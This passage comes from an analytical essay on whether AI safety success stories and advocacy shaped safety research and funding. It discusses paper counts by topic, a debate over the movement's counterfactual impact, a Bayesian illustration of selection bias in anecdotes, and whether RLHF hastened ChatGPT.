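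The compiler acknowledges several limits. Event counts partly reflect how thoroughly someone searched each year, and recent years got more attention. Keyword searches pick up irrelevant papers and can count the same paper under several topics. The dataset has no separate field for grant recipients. The compiler also describes any explanation of the trends as interpretation.

### What researchers published

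Another 2026 project used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. The model labeled 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. The share of AI safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes one conference that had not yet taken place.

Interpretability had the most papers (657), followed by training models to behave as intended (457), resistance to adversarial inputs (298) and red-teaming (286). Only 26 were on policy and governance, which is unsurprising at technical conferences. The count leaves out reports, blog posts and workshop papers, where much safety research appears, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is unclear.

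The researchers also looked for links between the papers and a list of safety organisations and funders. They found links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (about 16%) of the 954 from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve. Their search probably missed some links, but the growth clearly came mostly from people outside the organisations they tracked. The safety movement may have persuaded these people that the subject mattered. They may also have turned to safety because language models had become the main object of research and misbehaved in interesting ways.

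### Did stories steer the effort?

Neither project recorded why anyone chose a topic or made a grant. Their figures can still be compared with what different explanations would predict.

| Explanation | Evidence that fits | Evidence that fits less well |
|---|---|---|
| Success stories attracted people | Red-teaming, the subject of well-known stories, has 286 papers | Interpretability has more than twice as many, and none of the six common stories is about it |
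| Companies needed the results | Training models to behave as intended improves products, and has 457 papers | Governance grants began growing years before ChatGPT |
| One donor set the agenda | Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest funder, is credited in 120 papers, 12 times as many as any other philanthropic funder | Most papers have no known link to any safety funder |
| Governments set priorities | Most money for evaluations came from government bodies | Interpretability grew with little grant money of any kind |
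| Some topics are easy to measure | Attack success rates suit conference papers | Tests for dangerous capabilities also produce scores, but have only 55 papers |

None of these explanations accounts for the whole pattern, and several could be true at once. The comparison is evidence against success stories being the main influence on research, because the largest topic grew without one. Stories may still have helped particular topics, such as red-teaming.

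The number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, but the timing does not settle whether the stories drew researchers in. The year before the increase included the launch of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit story, the pause letter, and the first White House commitments, any of which could have done so.

A better test would follow two topics that are equally easy to measure and equally useful to companies, only one of which has a famous story. If that topic grew faster than the other only after the story spread, that would be moderate evidence that the story mattered. Funders could provide more direct evidence by publishing the memos in which staff recommended grants, so that others could see which cases the staff cited. They could also run an experiment in which reviewers assess the same proposals with either a success story or a statistic attached, and compare how much money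 the reviewers recommend in each case.

Stories could also have influenced effort early on by persuading a few people who later controlled a lot of money. Counts of papers would not show this. Open Philanthropy provided most of the field's grant money for years, so a story that persuaded two or three of its staff could have had a large effect without becoming widely known.

### Would the field have developed anyway?

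In 2026 supporters of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, argued about whether its shift towards AI safety had paid off. The argument began when a former journalist who now works for a major funder of AI safety admitted to being wrong to dismiss the subject in 2015. A sceptic agreed that the safety community had been right about how quickly AI would improve, but asked whether the community had changed anything.

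The sceptic thought events might have gone much the same way without the movement. Films had made superintelligent machines familiar decades earlier. Companies had a commercial reason to study models' inner workings, because customers do not want a product nobody understands. Safety campaigners in Australia had urged the government to set up a safety institute, but official statements emphasised fake pornography and jobs, which suggested the government might have acted anyway.

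A defender of the movement conceded that for any single example it was hard to know what would have happened otherwise, whether the effect was good, and who deserved the credit, but argued that the examples were persuasive together. The movement had helped create and staff government institutes and independent testing groups, trained people to work on AI safety, and paid for policy campaigns. Some of this might have happened anyway, but it would have happened later.

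Another participant pointed out that this did not answer the sceptic, who doubted that institutes and training programmes had reduced risk. The defender replied that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is a fair explanation for the lack of evidence about final outcomes, but it is not evidence that risk fell. The examples are good evidence that the movement built a field. To show that it made AI safer, its defenders would also need evidence that the field's work changed how companies build or release models, and that those changes reduced harm.

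Safety organisations that predate ChatGPT are better evidence that the movement made a difference than those that came later. Interest in AI surged after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so governments might have set up safety institutes in 2023 without any encouragement from campaigners. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation founded in 2021, and the testing group ARC Evals both started before that surge, when such groups had few commercial or political reasons to exist.

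### When weak cases add up

The defender's argument depends on many weak examples adding up to strong evidence, which they can do if their weaknesses are unrelated. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a set of safety practices works, and that any one case would look favourable with probability 0.9 if the practices work and 0.6 if they do not. One favourable case raises the listener's estimate to about 27%. If ten independent cases all look favourable, the estimate rises to about 94%, because 0.9<sup>10</sup> is about 58 times as large as 0.6<sup>10</sup>.

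Now suppose there is some chance, *f*, that people retell only favourable cases, and that there are always enough of these to choose from. In that situation the listener would hear ten favourable cases whether or not the practices worked. The chances of hearing them are then

if the practices work: *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.9<sup>10</sup>

if they do not: *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.6<sup>10</sup>

| Chance that people retell only favourable cases | Listener's estimate after ten favourable cases |
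|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% |

If there is even a 10% chance that the cases share this flaw, the ten together lose most of their weight as evidence. At 50%, they persuade the listener less than a single case without the flaw would. A list of every attempt, including the failures, would help more than an eleventh favourable story, which would add little.

Success stories share other flaws besides selection. Many come from the people who took the precaution, and most lack evidence about final outcomes. The GPT-2 delay and Anthropic's decision to hold back an early Claude both depended on rivals also waiting. Because the two cases share this weakness, combining them does little to correct it.

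Pieces of evidence give a claim stronger combined support when they have different weaknesses, as the classifier experiments and Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's safety policy do. The tests could be unrepresentative, and his account could be biased or misremembered, but a flaw in one would not cause a flaw in the other. Together they give stronger support than either does alone to the narrower claim that the policy made Anthropic's models harder to misuse.

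### Did safety work speed up AI?

Even a case that clearly changed events may have changed them for the worse. One participant in the 2026 discussion thought this a more serious criticism than the claim that the movement had achieved nothing. On this view, people worried about AI helped start the competition they now want to slow down, by getting technology leaders interested in powerful AI and supporting the companies that build it. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The participant had not studied this history closely enough to judge.

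The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of a model's answers they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a way to make AI do what people want. It also made language models more useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. The number of new papers matching search terms for RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

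Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in 2023. He argued that researchers needed to solve the simpler problem of training models on human preferences before they could make progress on harder ones. He also thought the work had done little to speed up AI, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and because someone else was more certain to develop RLHF as it became more valuable.

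Christiano knew the technical alternatives well, but he was also judging his own work. His argument is more convincing about AI progress over many years than about the timing of one product. If RLHF made ChatGPT good enough to release even a few months earlier, it could have brought forward the race that Anthropic said it wanted to avoid.

Christiano's point about other developers also limits the credit safety researchers can claim. If companies would soon have invented RLHF for commercial reasons, they would also have gained most of its safety benefits without the safety movement. Safety researchers could still deserve credit for what they learned by having the method early. Researchers could estimate RLHF's effect by retraining a language model from that period by imitation alone and asking people to compare it with the RLHF version. If users found the two almost equally helpful, that would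 support Christiano's view that RLHF did little to hasten ChatGPT.
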